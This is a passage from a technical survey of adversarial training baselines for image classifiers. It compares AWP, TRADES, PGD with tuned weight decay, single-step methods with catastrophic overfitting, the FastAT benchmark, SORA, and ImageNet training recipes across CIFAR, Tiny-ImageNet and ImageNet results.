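$$\min_\theta \max_{v}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta\in\Delta(x_i)} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta), y_i\big), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\| .$$

The developer attacks the images as usual, changes the weights in one step that increases the loss, computes the training gradient at the changed weights, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 moves by at most 0.1. The extra step adds one forward-backward pass to the 11 of plain PGD training, which is consistent with the measured increase of about 8% in training time.

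On CIFAR-100 with a PreActResNet-18, plain PGD training reached 27.22% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at its best checkpoint and 20.82% at its last. Adding adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) raised these to 30.71% and 30.28%, a gain of 3.5 points at the best checkpoint with almost no late decline. The direction of the weight change matters. In CIFAR-10 tests, random changes had almost no effect on robust accuracy until they were large enough to damage training.

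*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes most of AWP's benefit to suppressing robust overfitting, and finds that large weight changes reduce even the best robust accuracy. That is compatible with the higher peak on CIFAR-100. Early stopping avoids robust overfitting by ending training while the network still fits the attacked training images poorly, whereas AWP lets training remain useful for longer. A new regulariser that only beats early-stopped PGD training may therefore add nothing to AWP.

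Weight averaging is cheaper. After each update, the developer also updates a second copy of the weights,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta ,$$

and tests this copy instead of the latest weights. With τ = 0.995, the average reaches back about 200 updates, or half an epoch on CIFAR at a batch size of 128. It smooths out the fluctuations between updates, and it costs memory for one more copy of the network but no forward-backward passes. Gowal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, combined it with larger networks and a different activation function. RobustBench lists their WRN-70-16 at 30.03% on CIFAR-100 without extra data, but that figure can't show how much the averaging contributed. If a new method uses weight averaging, the baseline should too.

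Label smoothing with parameter $s$ and $C$ classes gives the correct class a target of $1-s+s/C$ and every other class a target of $s/C$. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit moves further ahead of the others. With $s = 0.2$ and ten classes, the targets are 0.82 and 0.02, so the loss is lowest when the lead is $\ln(0.82/0.02) \approx 3.7$ and rises if the network becomes more confident than that.

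Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that label smoothing with $s = 0.2$ raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.19% to 53.00% for a WRN-34-10. Part of such a gain can fail to reflect real robustness. On a ResNet-18, raising $s$ from 0 to 0.4 increased accuracy by 0.65 points under a 1,000-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, but lowered it by 0.11 points under an equally long attack on the difference between logits. Pang and colleagues recommend mild smoothing and warn that it can mask gradients.

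### How an untuned baseline creates an apparent advance

On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training with early stopping slightly exceeded the robust accuracy first reported for TRADES. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% for TRADES under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, compared with 47.04% for the PGD-trained model from Mądry's group. Rice and colleagues then reached 57.7% under the same attack with plain PGD training by keeping the best checkpoint. They noted that the TRADES code already stopped training one epoch after reducing the learning rate, so only TRADES had used early stopping in the original comparison.

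Early stopping explains only part of the change. Pang and colleagues compared the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found three different values of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. Mądry's group and Zhang's used 2 × 10⁻⁴, while Rice and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴. Training lengths ranged from 30 to 300 epochs. Pang and colleagues retrained both methods on a WRN-34-10 with each value of weight decay:

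| Loss | Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Gain from weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 48.72 | 52.19 | 3.47 |
| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.89 |
| Gain from TRADES | 2.22 | 1.64 | |

*AutoAttack accuracy in % on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both losses use the best checkpoint and the same mode of batch normalisation during the attack.*

Weight decay affects robust accuracy more than the loss does. A paper that compared TRADES at the larger value with plain PGD at the smaller one would report a gain of 5.11 points, but the gain is only 1.64 points when both use the larger value. Comparing TRADES at the smaller value with plain PGD at the larger one would put plain PGD 1.25 points ahead. At 10⁻⁴, which four of the 21 methods used, plain PGD's robust accuracy falls to 46.43%. The drop doesn't show up in clean accuracy, which stays between 85.9% and 86.2% for plain PGD at all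 three values.

In this comparison, TRADES still has higher robust accuracy than plain PGD, but its clean accuracy is about 2 points lower. Rice and colleagues' finding that plain PGD had caught up therefore arose partly because plain PGD had better weight decay, and partly because they tested with PGD rather than AutoAttack. Most of Pang and colleagues' results come from single runs, but when they trained TRADES with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.10 points, far smaller than the effects in the table.

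Some of AWP's reported gain may also come from this effect. The 53.08% for TRADES in the earlier comparison matches the leaderboard figure for the original TRADES model, which Zhang's group trained with the smaller weight decay. AutoAttack tested that model at 0.031. A note under the AWP results implies that some of the figures come from the leaderboard. Pang and colleagues' retrained TRADES averaged 53.94% at 8/255. Against that baseline, AWP's gain is about 2.2 points instead of 3.1, which is still substantial.

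Other settings can matter as much. Replacing SGD with Adam in plain PGD training lowered a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy by more than 4 points. Pang and colleagues caution that their best settings may not carry over from CIFAR-10 to other datasets. An evaluator using CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet should therefore retune the baseline, with as many trial runs as the new method received, and use held-out images to choose between them.

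### CIFAR-100 results on one network

The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, in a copy from April 2026, has 13 entries for a WRN-34-10 trained without extra or generated images.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKL with AutoAugment | 65.93 | 32.52 | A learned set of image transformations |
| IKL | 65.76 | 31.91 | |
| Augmentation strategy | 68.75 | 31.85 | More varied image transformations |
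| Learnable boundary guidance with AWP | 62.99 | 31.20 | Guidance from an undefended network |
| Data filtering | 64.32 | 31.13 | A filtered training set |
| Learnable attack strategy | 64.89 | 30.77 | A second network sets the training attack |
| Low temperature distillation | 64.07 | 30.59 | Soft labels from a teacher network |
| Scaling to large perturbations | 65.73 | 30.35 | Designed for larger ε |
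| Learnable boundary guidance | 60.64 | 29.33 | ε = 0.031; guidance from an undefended network |
| AWP | 60.38 | 28.86 | |
| Learnable boundary guidance, other model | 70.25 | 27.16 | ε = 0.031; guidance from an undefended network |
| Backward smoothing | 62.15 | 26.94 | Cheaper single-step training |
| Progressive hardening | 62.82 | 24.57 | Attack strength grows during training |

*Accuracy in % at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 unless stated.*

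None of these entries is a plain PGD, TRADES or MART model, so we can't tell from the table how much any method adds to the standard losses on this network. The leaderboard doesn't list weight decay, the number of epochs, weight averaging or how the developers chose the checkpoint, and differences in any of these, as well as in the loss, may explain IKL's 3.05-point lead over AWP. Each figure has a standard error of almost half a point, so the order of neighbouring entries is also uncertain.

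The leaderboard allows a closer comparison for IKL, because two entries use a WRN-28-10 and 50 million generated images. IKL reaches 39.18%, and the other model's best known figure is 38.77%. The gap is 41 images out of 10,000, although IKL also has 1.3 points more clean accuracy. This suggests that the loss helps much less than the 3-point lead over AWP would suggest, at least when training images are plentiful.

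### Which baseline suits which claim

Plain PGD training is the right first baseline for a paper about a new loss or a new training attack. Of the three older losses, it has the fewest settings to tune and the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It should be run with early stopping and a tuned weight decay, and a new method that can't beat it then needs no further comparison. Single-step baselines are more relevant for methods meant to reduce training compute.

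TRADES suits claims about the balance between clean and robust accuracy, because an evaluator can vary β and compare whole curves. It also suits training with unlabelled images, because its KL term doesn't use the label. The evaluator should always report β.

The main reason to include MART as a baseline is to allow comparison with earlier papers that used it. Its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is lower than that of plain PGD training, so outperforming MART alone is weak evidence that a new method is good. MART is still useful for testing whether a new method that reweights difficult images improves on an earlier one of the same kind.

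AWP belongs in the comparison whenever developers claim that a new method reduces overfitting on a dataset with few images per class, such as CIFAR-100. The most informative test adds AWP to both the baseline and the new method. If the new method's gain then disappears, it probably came from the same effect as AWP's. A method has to beat IKL to claim the best CIFAR-100 result on a WRN-34-10, but crediting the improvement to a new loss requires retraining IKL with the same augmentation, schedule and checkpoint selection instead of copying its leaderboard score.

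## Baselines for small training budgets

All the losses in the previous section are used with an attack of about ten steps, so each training image needs 11 or 12 forward-backward passes. Faster methods need about two. On small images they come close to the robust accuracy of ten-step training, but some fail suddenly and completely, and a careless evaluation can miss the failure.

### Cutting the inner attack to one step

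One backward pass through a network can produce gradients for both the weights and the pixels. PGD training uses only the pixel gradient from each attack step, while Shafahi and colleagues' free adversarial training uses both. It trains on each batch $m$ times in a row, updating the weights and the perturbation on every pass, and starts the next batch from the last perturbation. Each epoch therefore takes $m$ passes per image, so the developer runs fewer epochs. With $m = 8$, a 10-epoch run takes 80 passes per image, compared with 330 for 30 epochs of ten-step PGD training.

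Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that a single gradient step can work if it starts from a random point. Their method, FGSM-RS, computes

$$\eta \sim \mathcal U(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)^d, \qquad \delta = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big),$$

and updates the weights on $x+\delta$. The recommended step size $\alpha$ is 10/255 for ε = 8/255. With only one attack step, training costs two passes per image.

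If a colour value is 100, ε = 8 and the gradient points upwards, the random start lies between 92 and 108. The step adds 10, and the projection reduces anything above 108 to 108. The final change is therefore between +2 and +8, and is the full +8 about 62% of the time. Plain FGSM training always moves the value by 8.

N-FGSM, from 2022, adds random noise between −2ε and 2ε to each pixel value, takes a step of size ε, and does not project the result back to within ε of the original image. If ε is 8 and the step raises a pixel value, the total change can be anywhere from −8 to +24, so many training images lie outside the limit used for evaluation. The wider noise and the missing projection add no forward or backward passes.

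GradAlign, from 2020, keeps the FGSM-RS attack and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y),\ \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big).$$

A single-step attack works well when the gradient points in the same direction throughout the permitted region, and the penalty trains the network to have such a gradient. Training with the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that it took about three times as long as training with FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10.

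### Catastrophic overfitting

In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet with plain FGSM at 8/255. The resulting networks had 36.6% accuracy on clean images, 88.2% on FGSM images and 0.01% under ten-step PGD, so they had no real robustness despite their high FGSM accuracy. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy falls to almost zero while FGSM accuracy rises sharply, often within a single epoch.

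Adversarial training with a fixed single step can collapse because the step always lands at the same distance from the image. The network can lower its training loss by classifying correctly at that distance, without doing so anywhere in between. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. One collapsed CIFAR-10 network had 38% accuracy against FGSM at 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255, but PGD reduced its accuracy to below 0.2% at all three sizes.

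Suppose the loss along the attack direction is a parabola that peaks at 3/255. The loss returns to its starting value at 6/255, and at 8/255 it is lower than on the clean image. A single step of 8/255 therefore overshoots the peak and produces an easier image than the original, while PGD with steps of 2/255 stays near the peak and finds the error. Training on the easier image then encourages more curvature, which makes the next single step even less effective. This feedback would explain why the collapse is so sudden.

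A larger ε makes the step longer, which gives the loss more room to curve along it. MultiGrad, a single-step method that changes a pixel only where several random starts give the same direction, kept 36.65% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 when Teymourian and colleagues trained it at ε = 12/255. At 16/255, its accuracy was 0.00%, while N-FGSM had 29.23%. Longer training also raises the risk of collapse, because a collapse can start at any of the additional updates and single-step training rarely recovers from one.

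The held-out PGD check used for early stopping also detects a collapse in robustness, which FGSM accuracy can't do because it rises during the collapse. With 500 images and ten steps, the check adds about 5% to the compute for an epoch of single-step training on CIFAR.

Teymourian and colleagues propose an earlier signal of collapse that adds almost no computation. They compute the cosine similarity between the pixel gradient used for the attack and the pixel gradient at the attacked image. The backward pass for the weight update can supply the second gradient. The similarity stays fairly high while the loss surface is nearly flat and drops towards zero in a collapse. In the CIFAR-10 run they examine most closely, it began to fall about 50 batches (an eighth of an epoch) before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Normal values range from near 1 for vision transformers to about 0.7 for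 some ResNets, so a sudden fall is more informative than a fixed threshold.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on fast adversarial training have the same comparison problems as papers on losses. To address them, Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 methods, including two versions of PGD training, in one codebase. They use a ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. They train every method for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, label smoothing of 0.4 and no extra or generated data. They keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out training images, and average the results over three seeds. They don't state ε, though the figures are consistent with 8/255.

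| Method | CIFAR-10 | Minutes | CIFAR-100 | Minutes | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 | 117 | 26.90 | 117 | 19.77 | 476 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33 | 116 | 21.44 | 112 | 17.04 | 476 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 43 | 26.64 | 39 | 19.88 | 191 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 | 44 | 26.29 | 44 | 19.55 | 187 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 49 | 14.41 | 52 | 10.20 | 255 |
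| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 | 30 | 26.20 | 31 | 18.74 | 167 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 94 | 25.37 | 94 | 17.87 | 599 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 32 | 24.86 | 34 | 18.79 | 136 |
| Free | 44.34 | 33 | 21.76 | 33 | 13.51 | 138 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 | 32 | 21.42 | 34 | 16.33 | 135 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 | 33 | 16.62 | 35 | 14.87 | 135 |
| ELLE | 32.46 | 49 | 21.21 | 49 | 18.81 | 321 |

*AutoAttack accuracy in % and training time, from Pan and Yao.*

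In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, 15 of the 19 methods that use less training compute than PGD have higher robust accuracy than PGD without weight averaging, but none exceeds PGD with weight averaging. Pan and Yao say they apply weight averaging to every method, so the averaged version is the fair reference. Their claim that single-step methods can surpass PGD training depends mostly on the comparison with the unaveraged version.

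LIET, which removes label information during training to prevent collapse, comes closest to averaged PGD overall. It is 0.50 points behind on CIFAR-10 in 37% of the training time, and 0.26 points behind on CIFAR-100 in 33%. On Tiny-ImageNet it leads by 0.11 points in 40% of the time, though this is smaller than the 0.16-point standard deviation of the PGD runs. Its clean accuracy is lower, at 50.47% on CIFAR-100 compared with 57.62% for averaged PGD. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so an independent replication would be valuable.

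FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training, has 56.61% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and is only slightly less robust than LIET. However, it needs 18.6 GB of GPU memory on Tiny-ImageNet, while LIET needs 4.6 GB. FGSM-RS-CS, a variant of FGSM-RS designed to make training converge more smoothly, is the fastest method on CIFAR-10 and loses less than two points to averaged PGD there.

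ELLE penalises a loss that isn't close to linear between random points near the image. Its CIFAR-10 result has a standard deviation of 25.27 points across the three seeds. Since no method averages much above 50%, the figures imply two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under ten-step PGD the standard deviation was only 3.46 points around a mean of 50.74%, so even the worst seed must have scored at least about 46%. A network with almost no robust accuracy therefore passed the same kind of test that Pan and Yao used to choose checkpoints. Ten-step PGD is enough to catch an ordinary collapse during training, but the final model from every seed needs testing with AutoAttack.

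Plain FGSM's robust accuracy in Pan and Yao's table is surprisingly high for a method that usually collapses. Teymourian and colleagues report 0.00% for it on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture. The difference probably comes from checkpoint selection, because Pan and Yao's FGSM networks have only 69% clean accuracy, as one would expect from checkpoints saved early, before the collapse. Their table thus shows the best result each method reached at any point in training, and does not show how often a method would have failed without a held-out PGD check.

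### What the benchmark's controls leave out

Pan and Yao use one small network per dataset, so their ranking can't show which methods would still perform well on a larger network. Teymourian and colleagues tested this at a perturbation size of 8/255, with three seeds and their own shorter training setup.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 |
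|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 42.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ZeroGrad | 43.05 | 0.00 | 20.81 | 0.09 |
| GradAlign | 42.49 | 43.63 | 20.67 | 7.74 |
| N-FGSM | 43.95 | 45.26 | 21.75 | 23.74 |
| Two-step PGD | 42.30 | 42.69 | 20.72 | 22.29 |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.15 | 47.17 | 22.88 | 25.20 |

*AutoAttack accuracy in %.*

ZeroGrad, which leaves pixels with small gradients unchanged, is slightly ahead of FGSM-RS and GradAlign on the small CIFAR-10 network but useless on the large one. N-FGSM stays within about 2.2 points of ten-step PGD in all four settings, which makes it the safest first choice among the older single-step methods. Two-step PGD needs three passes instead of two and is slightly less robust than N-FGSM here, but it didn't collapse in any setting where Teymourian and colleagues ran it.

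Using identical settings for every method can also be unfair to some of them. NuAT penalises differences between a model's clean and attacked outputs. In Pan and Yao's results, it ranks second on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100. Teymourian and colleagues found that NuAT's usual penalty weight of 4 makes training collapse on datasets with many classes. With a weight of 1, they obtained 22.19% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, compared with Pan and Yao's 14.41%, even though their other results on that network are generally lower. NuAT's low ranking may therefore be due more to the penalty weight than to the method.

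Shared additions such as weight averaging and label smoothing may not help every method equally, although Pan and Yao treat them as neutral. For N-FGSM with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao report 47.77%, while Teymourian and colleagues report 43.96%. This gap of almost four points must come from the training setup, and it is larger than most of the gaps between methods. Neither group trained on the full ImageNet dataset.

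### SORA on ImageNet-100

SORA, the method Teymourian and colleagues propose, shortens the attack step when the loss surface bends. Write $g$ for the pixel gradient at the start of the step, $p$ for its sign, and $g'$ for the gradient at the attacked image. If the loss along the step is a parabola, a step of size $\alpha$ reveals where the peak lies:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p^{T} g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}.$$

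In the earlier example, with a peak at 3/255 and a step of 8/255, the slope falls from 1 at the image to −1.67 at the end of the step. This gives $r = -1.67$ and $\alpha^* = 8/2.67 = 3$ in units of 1/255, which matches the peak. SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, averages $r$ over recent batches and caps the result at 2ε. It then draws each pixel value's step at random between zero and $\alpha^*$. It applies the estimate to the next batch, so it still needs two passes per image.

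On CIFAR-10, the estimate stays at its cap for almost all of training, so the adaptive part has no effect and SORA's 43.83% matches N-FGSM. The adaptive part becomes active on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 117,000 training images.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 15.98 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 49.38 | 15.52 |
| AAER | 48.26 | 17.18 |
| SORA | 57.26 | 18.56 |

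*Accuracy in % for a PreActResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.*

SORA's clean accuracy is about 8 points above N-FGSM's and 9 above AAER's. AAER penalises images whose loss falls after the attack step. SORA's 1.38-point lead over AAER in robust accuracy is much less certain. Each method was run only once, and with 5,000 test images the sampling error of the difference is about 0.8 points if the two results are treated as independent. The perturbation limit of 8/255 is also twice the ImageNet standard, so these figures aren't comparable with RobustBench's.

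The ImageNet-100 results don't include PGD training, which outperformed SORA on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images on which most single-step methods collapse. SORA reached 35.54% there, compared with 40.84% for two-step PGD and 50.70% for ten-step PGD. SORA isn't always the best single-step method either. With a WRN-28-10 on Tiny-ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 14.31%, against 16.58% for N-FGSM, although its clean accuracy was 6 points higher.

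### Attacking only some of the images

Another way to save compute is to keep the ten-step attack but apply it to fewer images. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of each batch, favouring images with a small margin (the correct logit minus the highest wrong one). They also train on the unattacked versions of all images in the batch.

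Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacking only a selected quarter of the images. The model reached 40.25% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 38.02% when they attacked every image and 30.23% when they chose the quarter at random. The method should need roughly a third as many passes as full PGD training, but the measured time fell only from 256 to 199 minutes, or 22%, although they describe this as nearly a twofold reduction.

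Ye and colleagues' robustness figures are hard to trust. Their network trained without any attack kept 11.55% accuracy under their PGD attack at 8/255, where Teymourian and colleagues measured 0.00% with only ten steps. Ye and colleagues' full PGD baseline is also about 13 points below the one Teymourian and colleagues trained with the same architecture. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack in their setup but report no results from it, and they tested only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their experiment doesn't establish selecting images by margin as a baseline, though the method may well be useful.

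### Penalising the input gradient on ImageNet

It is also possible to train without attacking any images. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by about $g^{T}\delta$, where $g$ is the pixel gradient. Under an ℓ∞ limit this rise is at most $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$, which an FGSM step achieves. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, add this estimate to the loss on clean images:

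$$\mathcal L = 0.8\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\big\lVert\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The factor $\sigma = 0.225$ converts ε to the scale of the normalised pixels. A Swin-B transformer was trained on all of ImageNet for 100 epochs from an ordinary pretrained network, and the result was compared with that of three-step PGD training from a similar start.

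| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

*Accuracy in % under AutoAttack at the stated ℓ∞ limits.*

Training with the penalty takes 63% as long as PGD training, but robust accuracy is 4.5 points lower at 4/255. The gap is only 0.4 points at 1/255, as expected of a method that treats the loss as linear near each image. The penalty also depends on smooth activation functions. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 with the usual ReLU activations, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, clean accuracy dropped sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. With GELU, which is smooth, the same network performed similarly to an adversarially trained one.

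Single-step adversarial training is closer to the gradient penalty in compute than three-step PGD is. Counting forward and backward passes separately, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues put the penalty at five passes per batch and three-step PGD at eight. By the same count, FGSM-RS or N-FGSM takes four. An evaluator who wants to use the gradient penalty as a low-compute ImageNet baseline should therefore also train the same Swin-B with a single-step attack, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't include in their main comparison.

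## Baselines on ImageNet: architecture, pretraining and scale

In 2020, the usual robust baseline on ImageNet was a ResNet-50 with about 35% robust accuracy at 4/255. The top models on the RobustBench leaderboard now reach almost 60%. Those with the best documentation still use plain PGD training, so new losses explain little of the gain. Researchers switched architectures, started from pretrained networks, trained for longer and used bigger models, often changing several of these at once. An evaluator who wants to credit the gain to any one change has to find pairs of models that differ in little else.

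### A standard recipe, step by step

A common starting point is the training recipe from the ARES study, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (journal version 2025). Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it to train their Swin-B, a medium-sized vision transformer.

1. Start from a network that already classifies clean images well. The full ARES schedule lasts 300 epochs. The pretrained start let Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues stop after 100, which cut a run on eight V100 GPUs from about three weeks to one. CIFAR runs are short enough that most papers start from random weights.
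2. Attack every image with three PGD steps at 4/255. This takes four passes per image instead of the 11 that are usual on CIFAR. A short attack is easier to justify here, because the permitted range for each pixel value is half as wide.
3. Augment the images heavily, with random distortions, blends of two images (mixup) and erased patches, and smooth the labels. Cropping and flipping are often enough on CIFAR. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, and developers use augmentation to compensate. This is the most disputed step.
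4. Update the weights with AdamW. CIFAR papers mostly use SGD, which suits convolutional networks but often trains transformers badly.
5. Keep a running average of the weights and test that copy. The averaging rate needs resetting for ImageNet because an epoch has far more updates. At a batch size of 1,024, an average over the last 200 updates covers about four epochs on CIFAR but only a sixth of an epoch on ImageNet.

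The shorter run reached 56.12% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 56.16% of the Swin-B that the ARES group released. In this case, pretraining seems to have replaced about 200 epochs of adversarial training without raising the final accuracy. A paper that starts from a pretrained checkpoint should name the checkpoint and its training images, since some public checkpoints were trained on far more than ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million.

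Even the shortened recipe requires a lot of compute. It takes about 512 million forward-backward passes, compared with 110 million for 200 epochs of ten-step training on CIFAR, and each ImageNet pass processes an image with 49 times as many pixels.

### From ResNet-50 to vision transformers

Salman and colleagues released the standard early baselines in 2020. Their ResNet-50 has 34.96% robust accuracy, and their WRN-50-2, a ResNet-50 with wider layers, has 38.14%. The wider network gains only about three percentage points but needs 2.8 times as many floating-point operations (FLOPs) per image.

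*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 architectures on ImageNet under matched training settings and ranked vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, above convolutional networks for adversarial robustness. This ranking is weak evidence about which architecture to train adversarially. It appears to describe mainly undefended networks, since the study treated adversarial training as a separate factor. Undefended networks have essentially no robust accuracy at 4/255, and any differences between them show up only at much smaller perturbation sizes, such as the 0.5/255 that the study also tested.

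Early adversarial training of transformers was disappointing. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) traced this to the training recipe in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*. They started with the transformer XCiT-S12, which is about the size of a ResNet-50 and, after ordinary training, 6 points more accurate on clean images. After adversarial training with the usual transformer settings, its robust accuracy was only 28.70%, while Bai and colleagues had reached 35.51% with a ResNet-50 that used smooth GELU activations.

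To find better settings, Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, including all 16 combinations of four strong augmentations. The most robust models used either none of the four or only random erasing. They then tested their changes on the full dataset, adding one at a time:

| XCiT-S12 on ImageNet | Clean | AutoAttack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68 | 28.70 | |
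| Raise ε gradually over the first ten epochs | 71.98 | 29.36 | +0.66 |
| Use only cropping, flipping and colour changes | 71.70 | 38.78 | +9.42 |
| Raise weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 | 72.34 | 41.78 | +3.00 |

*Accuracy in % at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.*

The architecture is the same in every row, so the 13-point gain comes entirely from training. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that attacked images are already hard to fit, and that strong augmentation uses up more of the network's capacity without an equal benefit on test images. In ordinary training, the same light settings lower XCiT-S12's clean accuracy by about 1.6 points, so a recipe tuned for clean accuracy can be a poor choice for adversarial training.

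They repeated the comparison with three other architectures of similar size:

| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | Usual recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-M12 | 22 | 34.08 | 34.72 |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 32.70 | 37.90 |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 28.70 | 41.78 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 0.08 | 44.44 |

*AutoAttack accuracy in %. ConvNeXt-T's training collapsed under the usual recipe. PoolFormer-M12 kept the smaller weight decay in both runs.*

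Changing the training recipe reverses the ranking. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, goes from having no useful robustness to ranking first. This result undermines the idea that transformers are more robust as a class. With the light recipe, architecture makes a difference of almost 10 points between models of roughly equal size.

The 100-class subset was good for choosing augmentations but misleading for comparing architectures. With the usual recipe, XCiT-S12 led DeiT-S by 21 points on the subset but trailed it by 4 on the full dataset. The subset figures come from AutoAttack's first component alone, but that can't explain a 25-point swing. An evaluator limited to 100 classes should use them to tune settings and avoid ranking architectures with them.

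Larger XCiT models did better, though the largest needed a stronger training attack. After training with a single FGSM step, XCiT-M12 reached 45.24% AutoAttack accuracy, while XCiT-L12, with more than twice as many parameters, reached only 43.78%. XCiT-L12 still looked more robust under ten-step PGD, with 52.22% against 51.50% for XCiT-M12, but under the cross-entropy version of APGD it scored 46.14% against 47.58%. Training XCiT-L12 with two steps raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.60%. This shows that an attack strong enough to train one network can be too weak for a larger one, even without the complete collapse of catastrophic overfitting.

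### Convolutional stems and design rules

A network's stem is the part that first turns pixels into features. A standard ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes each patch with a single linear layer. A convolutional stem instead shrinks the image gradually through several layers of small, overlapping filters. Four layers that each halve the width and height reduce the image from 224 × 224 to 14 × 14, so the rest of the network still receives 196 inputs.

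Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained ViTs and ConvNeXts with patch and convolutional stems. Switching to a convolutional stem noticeably improved robustness to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, and helped even more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. ConvNeXts with convolutional stems were the most robust to ℓ∞ attacks across a range of model sizes. They also improved the training scheme, which Singh and colleagues credit with part of the gain, so comparing one of these models with a patch-stem model from another paper would exaggerate the effect of the stem.

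CIFAR-10 provides a cleaner test of design rules. In 2023, Peng and colleagues proposed rules for the depth, width, stem and residual blocks of convolutional networks, and applied them to a WRN-70-16. The resulting RaWRN-70-16 beats the original by only 0.38 points under ℓ∞. Both networks have about 267 million parameters and were trained for 2,000 epochs on the same amount of data, so the architecture is the main difference. The rules may matter more for other networks, but this result gives no reason to expect a large gain from redesigning a well-trained WideResNet.

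### What the ARES models add

The ARES group trained many architectures with strong recipes. Reznik and colleagues list four of its models, all trained with three-step PGD at 4/255:

| Model | AutoAttack | 100-step PGD | Clean | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3 | 63.9 | 79.7 | 196.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1 | 61.7 | 78.8 | 197.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7 | 52.2 | 74.7 | 86.6 |
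| ResNet-101 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 71.0 | 44.5 |

*Accuracy in % on 1,000 images.*

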